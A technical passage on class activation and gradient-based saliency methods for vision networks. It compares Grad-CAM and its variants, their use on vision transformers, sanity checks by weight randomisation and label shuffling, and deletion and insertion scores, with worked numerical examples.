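Grad-CAM multiplies the first feature map by 0.5 and the second by −1. The sum is [[2, 0], [0, −2]], and the ReLU turns it into [[2, 0], [0, 0]].

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, skip the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and then adds up the feature maps:

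H_c(i, j) = Σ_k (∂S_c/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij

In the example, this gives [[2, 0], [0, 4]]. If the score is linear in this layer and has no constant term, it equals 0.5 × 4 + 2 × 2 = 6. The lower right cell contributes 4 of the 6, but Grad-CAM leaves it blank. The three gradients of −2 are at cells where the second feature map is zero, so they add nothing to the score, but they still make that map's average gradient negative.

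Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact in this sense for any network that ends in one linear layer. The gradient at a cell is then the cell's weight, so multiplying it by the cell's value gives one of the terms that the network adds up to get the logit. The proof does not cover networks with several fully connected layers, such as VGG, or layers before the last convolutional one. HiResCAM is gradient times input applied to the feature maps instead of the pixels, so beyond the proven case it has the same problems with saturation as gradient times input.

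The guarantee also applies to cells of the last layer, each of which responds to a large part of the photograph, and not to the pixels under a cell. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) show in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* that most methods of this family can highlight regions that cannot affect the model's output.

To measure the effect of averaging in practice, Draelos and Carin modified a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to end in one linear layer without pooling, then measured the distance between each Grad-CAM map and the exact contributions. On the ResNet, the average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes. HiResCAM's distance is zero by construction, so the experiment tests only Grad-CAM. In chest scans, Grad-CAM made it look as though a network had used the heart and the body wall to detect lung abnormalities, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

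People may still prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps from the ResNet without saying which method produced each map. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For dogs, they chose the Grad-CAM map as bigger in 71% of answers and the HiResCAM map in 14%. A larger highlight can cover the object better even if the network used only part of the object.

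### Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM and Score-CAM

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) addresses a different effect of averaging. Grad-CAM often highlights only part of an object, or only some of several objects of the same class. The paper explains this with three feature maps of 80 cells each, in which a pattern fills 15, 4 and 2 cells. Values and gradients are 1 in the filled cells and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM weights each map by its average gradient, so the weights are 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. A pattern that fills few cells therefore almost disappears from the sum, although each of its cells matters just as much.

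Grad-CAM++ uses only positive gradients and replaces the plain average with a weighted sum. In its standard form, for a network whose remaining layers are linear or ReLU, the weights simplify to

w_k = Σ_ij ReLU(g_ij) / (2 + g_ij × T_k)

up to a factor that is the same for all feature maps. Here g_ij is the gradient of the logit at a cell and T_k is the sum of the feature map's values. The three weights become 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50, so the largest is less than twice the smallest, compared with 7.5 times under Grad-CAM. The method still needs only one backward pass.

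In the 2 by 2 example, Grad-CAM++ gives the feature maps weights of 0.5 and 0.33 and returns [[2, 0], [0, 0.67]]. The hidden cell reappears, but its score is a third of the other cell's when it should be double. Because the method discards negative gradients, a feature map that counts against the class cannot lower the result. Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked 13 people to compare its maps with Grad-CAM's on 250 photographs. Grad-CAM++ received 110 points and Grad-CAM 56, with 84 for "same". The participants chose the map that best described the object, so the result does not show which map better describes the network.

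Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, in *LayerCAM*, wanted finer maps than the last layer can give. Their method multiplies each cell by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, but first sets negative gradients to zero:

L_c(i, j) = ReLU(Σ_k ReLU(∂S_c/∂A^k_ij) × A^k_ij)

In the 2 by 2 example, LayerCAM gives the same result as HiResCAM. The two methods differ at cells where some features add to the score and others subtract from it. If one feature adds 5 points at a cell and another subtracts 4, HiResCAM gives the cell 1 and LayerCAM gives it 5. Because LayerCAM keeps a separate weight for each cell, it can also be used at earlier layers, which have larger grids, and Jiang and colleagues merge the maps of several layers into one. A single backward pass supplies all the gradients, since it goes through the later layers to reach the early ones.

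Score-CAM (Wang et al., 2019) computes a weight for each feature map without using gradients. It enlarges the feature map to the size of the image, scales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies the image by it, so that only the region where the feature is active stays bright. The network then classifies the masked image, and the score of a baseline image is subtracted from the resulting class score. A softmax turns these differences into positive weights that sum to one.

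Wang and colleagues avoid gradients because of saturation and because a large gradient weight does not guarantee a large effect. Of three feature maps for one photograph, the one with the highest Grad-CAM weight, 0.035, covered an animal's head, but keeping only that region raised the class score least. Masking measures the effect directly, but it darkens the rest of the picture and so has the usual problem of choosing a baseline. The softmax also gives some weight to feature maps that lower the class score.

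The main obstacle is the amount of computation. A layer with 512 feature maps requires a forward pass for each of 512 masked images, plus one for the original and one for the baseline. These passes have to be repeated for every image and every model.

| Method | What multiplies a feature map's values | Forward passes | Backward passes | Map in the 2 by 2 example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | Weight in the final linear layer | 1 | 0 | Not applicable |
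| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 1 | 1 | [[2, 0], [0, 0]] |
| HiResCAM | Gradient at the same cell | 1 | 1 | [[2, 0], [0, 4]] |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted sum of positive gradients | 1 | 1 | [[2, 0], [0, 0.67]] |
| LayerCAM | Positive gradient at the same cell | 1 | 1 | [[2, 0], [0, 4]] |
| Score-CAM | Score of the masked image | 1 per feature map, plus 2 | 0 | Depends on the earlier layers |

The best method depends on the layers that follow the last convolutional layer. If these are global average pooling and one linear layer, as in a ResNet, CAM divides the logit exactly among image locations, and HiResCAM gives the same map. Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM cover more of the object but lose this exactness. If there is one linear layer and no pooling, HiResCAM is exact but Grad-CAM is not. For networks with several fully connected layers, none of these methods has a comparable guarantee.

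### Which layer to use

The last convolutional layer is the usual choice for convolutional networks. Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM maps for "tiger cat" at every convolutional layer of VGG-16 and found that the maps located the cat less well at layers closer to the input. Early layers respond to edges and textures that occur all over the image, so one weight per feature map cannot separate the cat's edges from those of the background. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from neighbouring layers were mostly similar but changed more where the network shrinks its feature maps.

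Grad-CAM therefore works poorly when an earlier layer is chosen to get a finer map. LayerCAM works better for this because its weights vary by position. HiResCAM can also be used at any layer, but its proof doesn't apply to the earlier ones.

### What enlarging does to apparent precision

A network such as ResNet-50 reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of 7 by 7 cells. The map therefore has only 49 values, and when it is enlarged to the size of the image, each value covers about a thousand pixels. *CAMERAS* (2021) gives the same ratio and calls the enlarged maps intrinsically low-resolution.

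Maps are usually enlarged with bilinear interpolation, which hides their coarse resolution by blending smoothly between the centres of neighbouring cells, 32 pixels apart. If one cell scores 1 and the next scores 0, the 0.5 contour always runs halfway between their centres, wherever the object's edge is. A smooth outline that seems to follow a dog's back may therefore match it only by coincidence. Nearest-neighbour enlarging draws each cell as a square, which looks cruder but shows the true resolution.

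A coarse grid can be enough to show which part of an image a classifier relies on. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses on image-search pictures in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. Grad-CAM maps showed that the network relied on faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of images the same, accuracy on a balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Finding the problem only required enough resolution to tell a face from a coat or a stethoscope. Thin objects are harder to locate, and the same researchers found that 14 by 14 maps missed bicycle frames.

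Zhou and colleagues produced a finer map by removing layers from GoogLeNet so that its final grid had 14 by 14 cells instead of 7 by 7. The new network located objects better but classified slightly worse. *CAMERAS* produces a finer map without changing the network, by combining feature maps and gradients from several scales.

Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed alongside Grad-CAM, multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map. Crowd workers who saw only the result identified which of two object classes it was for in 61% of cases, compared with 44% for guided backpropagation alone. The coarse Grad-CAM map supplies the class information, and guided backpropagation adds details such as stripes and whiskers. Because guided backpropagation would outline these details for almost any class, their appearance in the map is not evidence that the network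 used them.

### Whether to keep negative values

Grad-CAM uses a ReLU to set negative values to zero because these values often belong to other classes in the picture. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out the ReLU, the error in drawing boxes around ImageNet objects rose from 59.7% to 75.0%.

Negative values help explain a score. The cells of a CAM map average to the logit only if the negative values are kept. If a photograph shows a cat and a dog, a signed map for "cat" may show that the dog lowers the score, but applying the ReLU removes this information. Selvaraju and colleagues make separate maps of the regions that lower a score by reversing the sign of the gradient before averaging.

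The ReLU can also hide a fault in the method. In the 2 by 2 example, the signed Grad-CAM map has −2 in the lower right cell. The sign is wrong, but the nonzero value still shows that the cell matters, and the ReLU would replace it with zero. It is therefore safer to store the signed grid and apply the ReLU only for display. A signed map needs a colour scale centred on zero, because a scale that runs from the lowest value to the highest gives zero an arbitrary colour.

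### Carrying the method over to vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into square patches and turns each one into a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, an operation called attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from the others. The standard model ViT-B/16 uses 16×16-pixel patches, so a 224×224-pixel image gives 196 patch tokens. An additional class token collects information from the patches, and the classifier uses only the final value of this token.

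*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes the usual way to adapt Grad-CAM to a vision transformer. It drops the class token and arranges the 196 patch tokens in a 14 by 14 grid that matches the positions of their patches in the image. Each token has 768 numbers, so the grid provides 768 feature maps, and Grad-CAM can proceed as before. However, a token may no longer describe its own patch, because attention has mixed in information from other patches at every layer.

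When a transformer classifies from its class token, the final patch tokens don't affect the output, so their gradient is zero and averaging it to get the weights produces a blank map. A common solution is to use the tokens as they enter the last block, where they can still influence the class token through attention. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) points out that the original CAM formula applies directly to transformers that have no class token and average their patch tokens before one linear layer.

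"Grad-CAM on a vision transformer" can mean many different calculations. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists six places in each layer that can supply the feature maps and two ways of averaging the gradient. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so one image and class can produce 144 maps. When Wall and colleagues computed such maps for a photograph of a terrier, some highlighted the dog, some highlighted the surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Middle layers often gave more plausible maps than the last one, so researchers could pick whichever map looks best.

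Few papers give enough detail to rule this out. Wall and colleagues found that, of 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a related method on transformers, 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Only 26 justified the adaptation or cited earlier work that had made it. To reproduce a map, a reader needs to know the layer, the point within that layer, the output that was differentiated and the averaging rule.

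### How well it works on transformers, and the alternatives

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven transformers, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM placed 56% of its total score on the object, close to its 58% on ResNet-50 and well above the 18% expected from a random map. But its maps were much less stable on the transformer. On a measure of how much a map changes when the image changes slightly, Grad-CAM scored 1.94 on ViT-B/16 and 0.27 on ResNet-50.

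Grad-CAM performed worst on EfficientViT, which uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation. On the larger of two versions, only 27% of the score fell on the object. EfficientViT ends in a 7 by 7 grid, but its values vary much less from cell to cell than those of Swin, a transformer on which Grad-CAM reached 51%. The networks also differed in size, from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the type of attention may not explain the whole gap.

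Grad-CAM++ was even less reliable. On ViT-B/16, its brightest point fell inside the box around the object in 49% of images, below the 61% expected by chance. On ResNet-50, it did so in 97%. One possible reason is that token values can be negative, unlike feature maps that have passed through a ReLU, so the term 2 + g_ij × T_k in the formula can come close to zero and make a weight extremely large.

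Two alternatives are specific to transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, after mixing in an equal share of each token's own previous value, to estimate how much each patch feeds into the class token. It was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its brightest point was inside the box in only 64% of images. It does not use the class score, so the map is the same for every class. AttnLRP starts from the class score and passes it back through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each operation with special rules for attention. Its brightest point was inside the box in 83% of images, compared with 93% for Grad-CAM, and it was about twice as stable as Grad-CAM.

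Neither method has suitable rules for the other six transformers in the comparison. On the larger EfficientViT, older gradient methods worked better than Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad placed 45% of its score on the object and was more than five times as stable as Grad-CAM. VarGrad, which maps the variance of the gradient across noisy copies of the image instead of its average, placed 57% on the object. But VarGrad is not a general replacement, because its maps were extremely unstable on ViT-B/16 and Swin.

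These comparisons mostly test localisation rather than faithfulness. *HiLRP* (2026) examined 14 methods on 10 networks and found that a common faithfulness measure, which correlates scores with the effect of changing pixels, was indistinguishable from noise. It instead tested whether each method's scores add up to the total they are meant to divide and whether they agree with Shapley values. Only its own method, which also passes the score backwards through the network, remained valid for every type of transformer, while Grad-CAM failed both tests on linear attention. The first test favours methods designed to preserve the total, so agreement with Shapley values is stronger evidence.

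## Testing whether a map depends on the trained model

A saliency map can look convincing without depending on anything the network has learned. An edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a network, can produce output that looks much like a saliency map. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the two for an ImageNet network and found that maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were closest to the edge detector's output. They proposed two tests, which are to replace the trained weights with random numbers and to retrain the same architecture on shuffled labels. A map that describes what the network learned should change in both.

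### Randomising the weights

The weight test has four steps.

1. Compute the map of a test image for the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and compute the map again for the same image and class.
3. Measure how similar the two maps are.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until no trained weights remain.

This took 17 stages on the Inception v3 network. Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time while keeping the others trained, and got similar results.

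"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" measured similarity in four ways. The first two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, once with signed scores and once with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch. The fourth correlates histograms of gradients, which record the directions of local edges in each map. All four were close to zero on average between a gradient map and pure noise, so a clearly higher value means that the two maps still have something in common.

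The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed however many layers were random. For example, one Inception v4 network was trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from that of a network with completely random weights.

Two details weaken this result. Grad-CAM's maps on Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals by SSIM as those of the two failing methods, so its pass depends on the other measures. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug in the original code had kept guided backpropagation maps identical when early layers were randomised, but they still found that the maps ignored the later layers, which turn features into a class score.

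The results for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The bird in the test photograph remained visible after several stages of randomization, and the rank correlation of absolute scores stayed high, but the correlation of signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The image remains visible because both methods multiply by pixel values. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of a gradient. The effect is strongest for images with a black background, such as MNIST digits. In *A Note about* (2018), a reply to an earlier version of the test, Sundararajan and Taly argued that Integrated Gradients should be judged on its signed scores, which pass the test. A user who displays only absolute values discards the signs, the part of the map that responded to the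 weights.

### Shuffling the labels

For the label test, the user randomly permutes the labels of the training images and trains a new network with the permuted labels. Adebayo and colleagues trained theirs until it predicted the permuted labels of more than 95% of the training images, which it could do only by memorising them. Its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels, using the same test images. A map that stays the same when the diagnoses attached to a set of CT scans are randomised, for example, cannot show how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

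Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the highlighted areas in Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided backpropagation maps changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input maps changed mainly in sign and still showed the digit's shape. An analyst could easily mistake one of these maps for a sensible explanation, although the network had learned nothing about digits that carried over to new images.

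### Why guided backpropagation nearly redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows what guided backpropagation does in a network with random weights. A filter in the first layer responds to a patch of the image only if its weighted sum over the patch is positive. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two respond, and their sum is (2, 0), which is twice the patch.

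The backward pass multiplies each responding filter by the signal from the layer above and adds up the results. For the plain gradient, that signal is negative as often as positive in a random network, so the filters cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals, so the remaining filters reinforce one another and redraw the image patch, whichever class the user asked about.

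Nie and colleagues proved that the result approaches the input image as the number of filters grows. Fewer filters are needed when they are small, and about a thousand filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected layer, whose units each take in the whole image, produced a worse picture with 70,000 units than a convolutional layer did with 64 filters. Deconvolution also recovers the image, but only if the network contains max-pooling.

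In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the image. The first layer responds mainly to edges, so flat areas drop out, and later convolutional layers remove more of the background. The resulting map shows a sharp animal on a blank background, which is easy to mistake for an explanation of the class. The layers that determine the class have almost no effect on the map. When Nie and colleagues kept the trained weights of VGG-16 up to its last group of convolutional layers and randomised the rest, the map looked almost the same as before. They also altered a photograph of a panda slightly so that the network classified it as a "busby", a fur hat. This greatly changed the gradient map but not the guided backpropagation map.

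Some rules of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the family that includes AttnLRP, fail for a different reason. They pass back only positive shares of the class score, and Sixt and colleagues proved that dividing the score this way at every layer gradually erases the information about which unit it started on. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its score to the unit below it and 40% to that unit's neighbour. After one layer, a score that starts on the "cat" unit is split 60 to 40, and one that starts on the "dog" unit is split 40 to 60. After two layers, the splits are 52 to 48 and 48 to 52. After five, both are within 0.02 percentage points of an even split, so the maps for cat and dog are practically identical.

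On 200 ImageNet images, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random one. For some methods the two maps were nearly identical, with a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1. For the others, the SSIM was between 0.4 and 0.8. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline, was the only method with modified backward rules that passed. Its positive and negative scores can influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, it failed too. Whether an LRP map is sensitive to the class depends on the rule used. In networks built from linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, one LRP rule is identical to gradient times input, and its maps are sensitive to the class.

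*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such maps more favourably, arguing that they show the information from the image that the network uses in its decision, not a score for each input. It also criticises the earlier theories for describing known failures without predicting new behaviour. On this interpretation, guided backpropagation could still help a user see what information reaches the classifier, but not why it outputs one class rather than another.

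### The choice of task

A map can also stay the same because the trained network and the random one respond to the same part of the picture. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so even a random network may respond mostly to the digit. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that Adebayo and colleagues' choice of datasets therefore biased their results against guided backpropagation.

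They designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a part of the image that a random network would not favor. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some MNIST digits, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. In another, each image paired an object from one group of five ImageNet classes with an object from a second group, and the label depended only on the first. A ResNet18 fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. For a picture of an espresso next to a distracting object, the fine-tuned network's map covered only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both halves. This held for both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient, so both methods passed.

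The evidence is mainly example maps, but it shows that guided backpropagation depends on training. This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional layers determine which patches survive. A network that never needs the second group of objects can learn to filter them out early, so they won't appear in the map. The experiments with pairs do not test whether guided backpropagation can separate two objects that the same network has learned to recognise, a task it did badly in earlier comparisons.

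### Noise and the order of the layers

The test has a more basic problem when researchers use it to rank methods. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noise gets nearly the best possible score. One of the factors that make up SSIM is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives 0.50. Two unrelated noise maps have a covariance of zero and give 0.005. A noisy method therefore appears highly sensitive to the weights, even if the noise contains no useful information about them. This helps explain why plain gradients do so well. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomisation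 may itself add noise to the gradients by making the network's function less smooth.

Randomising from the output downwards also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights above them can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful map should leave it dark both before and after randomisation. Strong responses also tend to survive. If one activation is five times as large as another, both receive random weights, and the larger one makes a positive contribution, the smaller one's contribution exceeds it in only about 6% of cases.

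In a ResNet, skip connections carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained correlated with their original values. The network had changed only partly, so a saliency map that changed completely would have misrepresented it.

Binder and colleagues also blurred the highest-scoring patches and recorded how far the class probability fell. On three networks, guided backpropagation and several forms of LRP did better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, the reverse of their order in the weight test. The researchers conclude that the weight test can show whether randomisation affects a method's maps at all, but cannot rank the methods that pass.

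Whether a method passes the test can depend on the similarity measure. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the maps from SplitLRP, its own variant of LRP, before and after. The rank correlation was about 1.00 and the similarity of edge directions about 0.99, which would be a clear failure. SSIM was only 0.45 to 0.56, which on its own might look like a pass. Anyone who reports the test should give more than one measure and state whether the scores were signed.

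### Revised versions of the test

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tried to repair the test with Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), which averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing it. Smooth MPRT also randomises the layers in order, starting with the one nearest the pixels, so that strong activations from trained early layers cannot pass through. Averaging made the gradient methods look considerably less sensitive to the weights and barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the kind of noise that averaging removes accounts for only a small part of that difference.

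Efficient MPRT does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and computes the entropy, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after full randomisation:

(entropy for the random network − entropy for the trained network) / entropy for the trained network

If the entropy rises from 1.5 to 2.1, the score is 0.4. A positive score is desirable because a random network's map should contain less structure. The calculation needs only two maps per image, but it does not account for where the high and low values are. If randomisation moved the highlight from a dog's head to the grass and kept the same mix of values, the score would be zero.

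Hedström and colleagues applied this version to ten attribution methods on four combinations of network and dataset. No method was consistently best, and no method's maps became as disordered as random scores, even when the whole network was randomized.

The revisions have not made the test suitable for every method. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) applied the original and both revised versions to Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt, ResNet50 and VGG16. All the values were zero or very small, with no trend as the networks became more accurate, and the paper concludes that these measures are unsuitable for Grad-CAM. Values near zero are also hard to compare across the versions, because in the original and smooth tests they mean the map has changed completely, while in the efficient test they mean its complexity has not changed.

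### Results on vision transformers

Researchers have begun to apply the weight test to transformers, where a "fully randomised" model can still contain trained values. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomises the linear and convolutional layers of ViT-B/16 but keeps the trained values of the normalisation layers, the position information, the class token and the projections that feed the attention operation. Adebayo and colleagues, in contrast, also randomised the normalisation variables when they tested Inception v3. A map that changes little after the transformer version of the test may depend on the parts that are still trained, so a report of the test needs to list them.

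*Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) applied the attribution method Grad-ECLIP to ViT-B/16 and found that the maps changed visibly as more of the model's weights were randomised. It concludes only that the maps depend on learned parameters as well as the structure of the image. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested a transformer designed to be easier to interpret and also found low similarity between maps from before and after randomisation. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees", a stronger claim than the test supports.

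Passing both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests is, as Sarpong and Commey put it, necessary but not sufficient. For example, a map that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would change completely in both tests but explain nothing. A clear failure is much more informative than a pass, provided the scores are signed and the trained and random networks should rely on different things for the task. Such a failure rules out using the method to compare models or combine their maps, because maps that don't depend on the weights will agree however much the models differ. The remaining tests in this section check for faults that a method can have even if it passes these two.

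### Two networks with the same outputs

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, tested whether a map changes when the classification stays the same. They added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel it. If the first layer of the original network computes w · x + b, a second network that receives x + m keeps the weights w and uses the bias b − w · m. Both networks then compute the same values from the first layer onwards, so they classify every image the same way.

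Two networks that classify two-pixel images show what happens to the maps. The first computes 2x₁ + x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the pixel values, with black as 0 and white as 1. The second computes 2x₁ + x₂ + 3, with black as −1 and white as 0. If the first pixel is black and the second is white, both networks output a logit of 1.

| Method | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
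| Gradient times input | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | (0, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Gradient times input moves all the credit from one pixel to the other. Integrated Gradients does the same with a baseline of zeros, because zero means black for the first network and white for the second. The difference disappears if the baseline is a black picture converted in the same way as the image. Both zero-baseline maps satisfy completeness, so checking their sums would not reveal the problem.

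The shift does not affect methods that use only gradients, such as the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. It also does not affect Grad-CAM at a later layer, since everything after the first layer is identical. Such shifts occur in practice because software packages scale pixels differently, some from 0 to 1 and others around the average training image. Before comparing contribution maps from several networks, a user should check that the baseline is the same picture for all of them, not just the same pixel value.

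People can also manipulate a network's saliency maps without changing its predictions, so a map supplied by someone with an interest in the result is weak evidence about the model.

### How arbitrary logit gradients are

Srinivas and Fleuret (2021), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, apply a similar argument at the other end of the network. Take any function g of the image and add it to every logit:

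S′_k(x) = S_k(x) + g(x)

In the softmax, the factor exp(g(x)) appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. All the probabilities stay the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit becomes

∂S′_c/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x + ∂g/∂x

Since g is arbitrary, so is the added term, and two networks that give identical probabilities can therefore have logit maps that highlight different objects. Ordinary training does not prevent this, because its objective depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

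The original class activation map (CAM) has the same weakness. Adding the same number to every class's weight for a feature map leaves the probabilities unchanged, but adds a multiple of that feature map to every class's map. CAM still divides the logit exactly among the cells, but part of that logit may have no effect on which class the model predicts.

The added term also cancels in the gradient of a probability and in the gradient of the difference between two logits. This gives a stronger reason for Lerma and Lucas's preference for probabilities, but gradients can still vanish in confident networks. It also doesn't show that normally trained networks contain a large shared term, and logit maps generally worked better in the experiments with planted patterns.

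One way to avoid both problems is to subtract the average of all the logits from the logit of the chosen class before taking the gradient. With logits of 5, 3 and 1, the average is 3, so this centred logit is 2 for the first class, and it stays 2 if every logit rises by 10. The original logit is still a reasonable default for a quick look at one network. If its map differs clearly from the map of the centred logit, the difference comes from the part that all classes share, and the centred logit's map is the better guide to why the network chose this class.

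### A network that cannot see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau trained a network similar to VGG that could not use the lower part of the image, so a faithful map would leave that area blank. Most of the class activation methods they tested still gave that area positive scores. They measured this on two sets of images made for the purpose, and also analysed Grad-CAM mathematically in a simple masked network with untrained weights.

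Averaging the gradient is enough to make Grad-CAM highlight a region that the classifier does not use. Suppose a feature map has two cells, with a value of 2 at the top and 3 at the bottom, and only the top cell feeds into the classifier. The gradient is 1 at the top and 0 at the bottom, so its average is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies both cells by 0.5 and returns 1 and 1.5, so the bottom cell is brighter even though the classifier cannot use it. The map would still change if the weights were random, so Grad-CAM can pass the weight test and still make this error. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and returns 2 and 0. In a network that ends in global average pooling, this error cannot occur at the last layer because every cell there affects the logit.

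## Testing whether the highlighted regions drive the prediction

A map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong region. A more direct test is to change the highlighted region and see whether the prediction changes. However, any such change also produces an image unlike those in the training data, which can itself alter the prediction. Much of the work on these tests tries to separate this effect from the effect of removing the region's information. Other tests compare the map with an object people have outlined, or use images in which researchers have planted the signal.

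### Deletion and insertion curves

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced two widely used scores. To compute the deletion score, the user removes pixels from the image, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the class probability after each step. For the insertion score, the user starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores pixels in the same order, again recording the probability. Each score is the area under the curve of these probabilities. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

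Suppose a photograph of a goldfish has four equal patches, showing the head, body, tail and water. Map 1 ranks them in that order, and map 2 in the reverse order. The table gives the probability of "goldfish" as more of the image changes.

| | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, map 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Deletion, map 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.66 |
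| Insertion, map 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| Insertion, map 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The area in the first row is 0.25 × (0.70 + 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.05) = 0.31, where each number in the brackets is the average of two neighbouring probabilities. Map 1 does better on both scores. The scores depend only on the order of the pixels, so we cannot tell from them whether the head matters slightly more than the body or ten times as much.

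Petsiuk and colleagues used the scores to test their own method, RISE, which dims random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the class probability of the masked image. With a ResNet50 on ImageNet photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. The test probably favours RISE, because RISE also uses masked images to build its maps.

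The scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. If the user inserts an oval region into a plain grey canvas, the network may classify it as a balloon. Petsiuk and colleagues therefore start insertion from a blurred image, which avoids sharp edges around the restored parts. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

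The two scores can rank methods differently, so reporting only one may determine which method looks best. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps do better on deletion and spread-out maps do better on insertion, where they bring in more secondary information. It favors deletion because the first steps stay close to the real photograph. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on ImageNet, at 0.50 compared with 0.28 for a form of LRP. The LRP method did better on deletion, at 0.014 compared with 0.044 for RISE.

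### Retraining after removal

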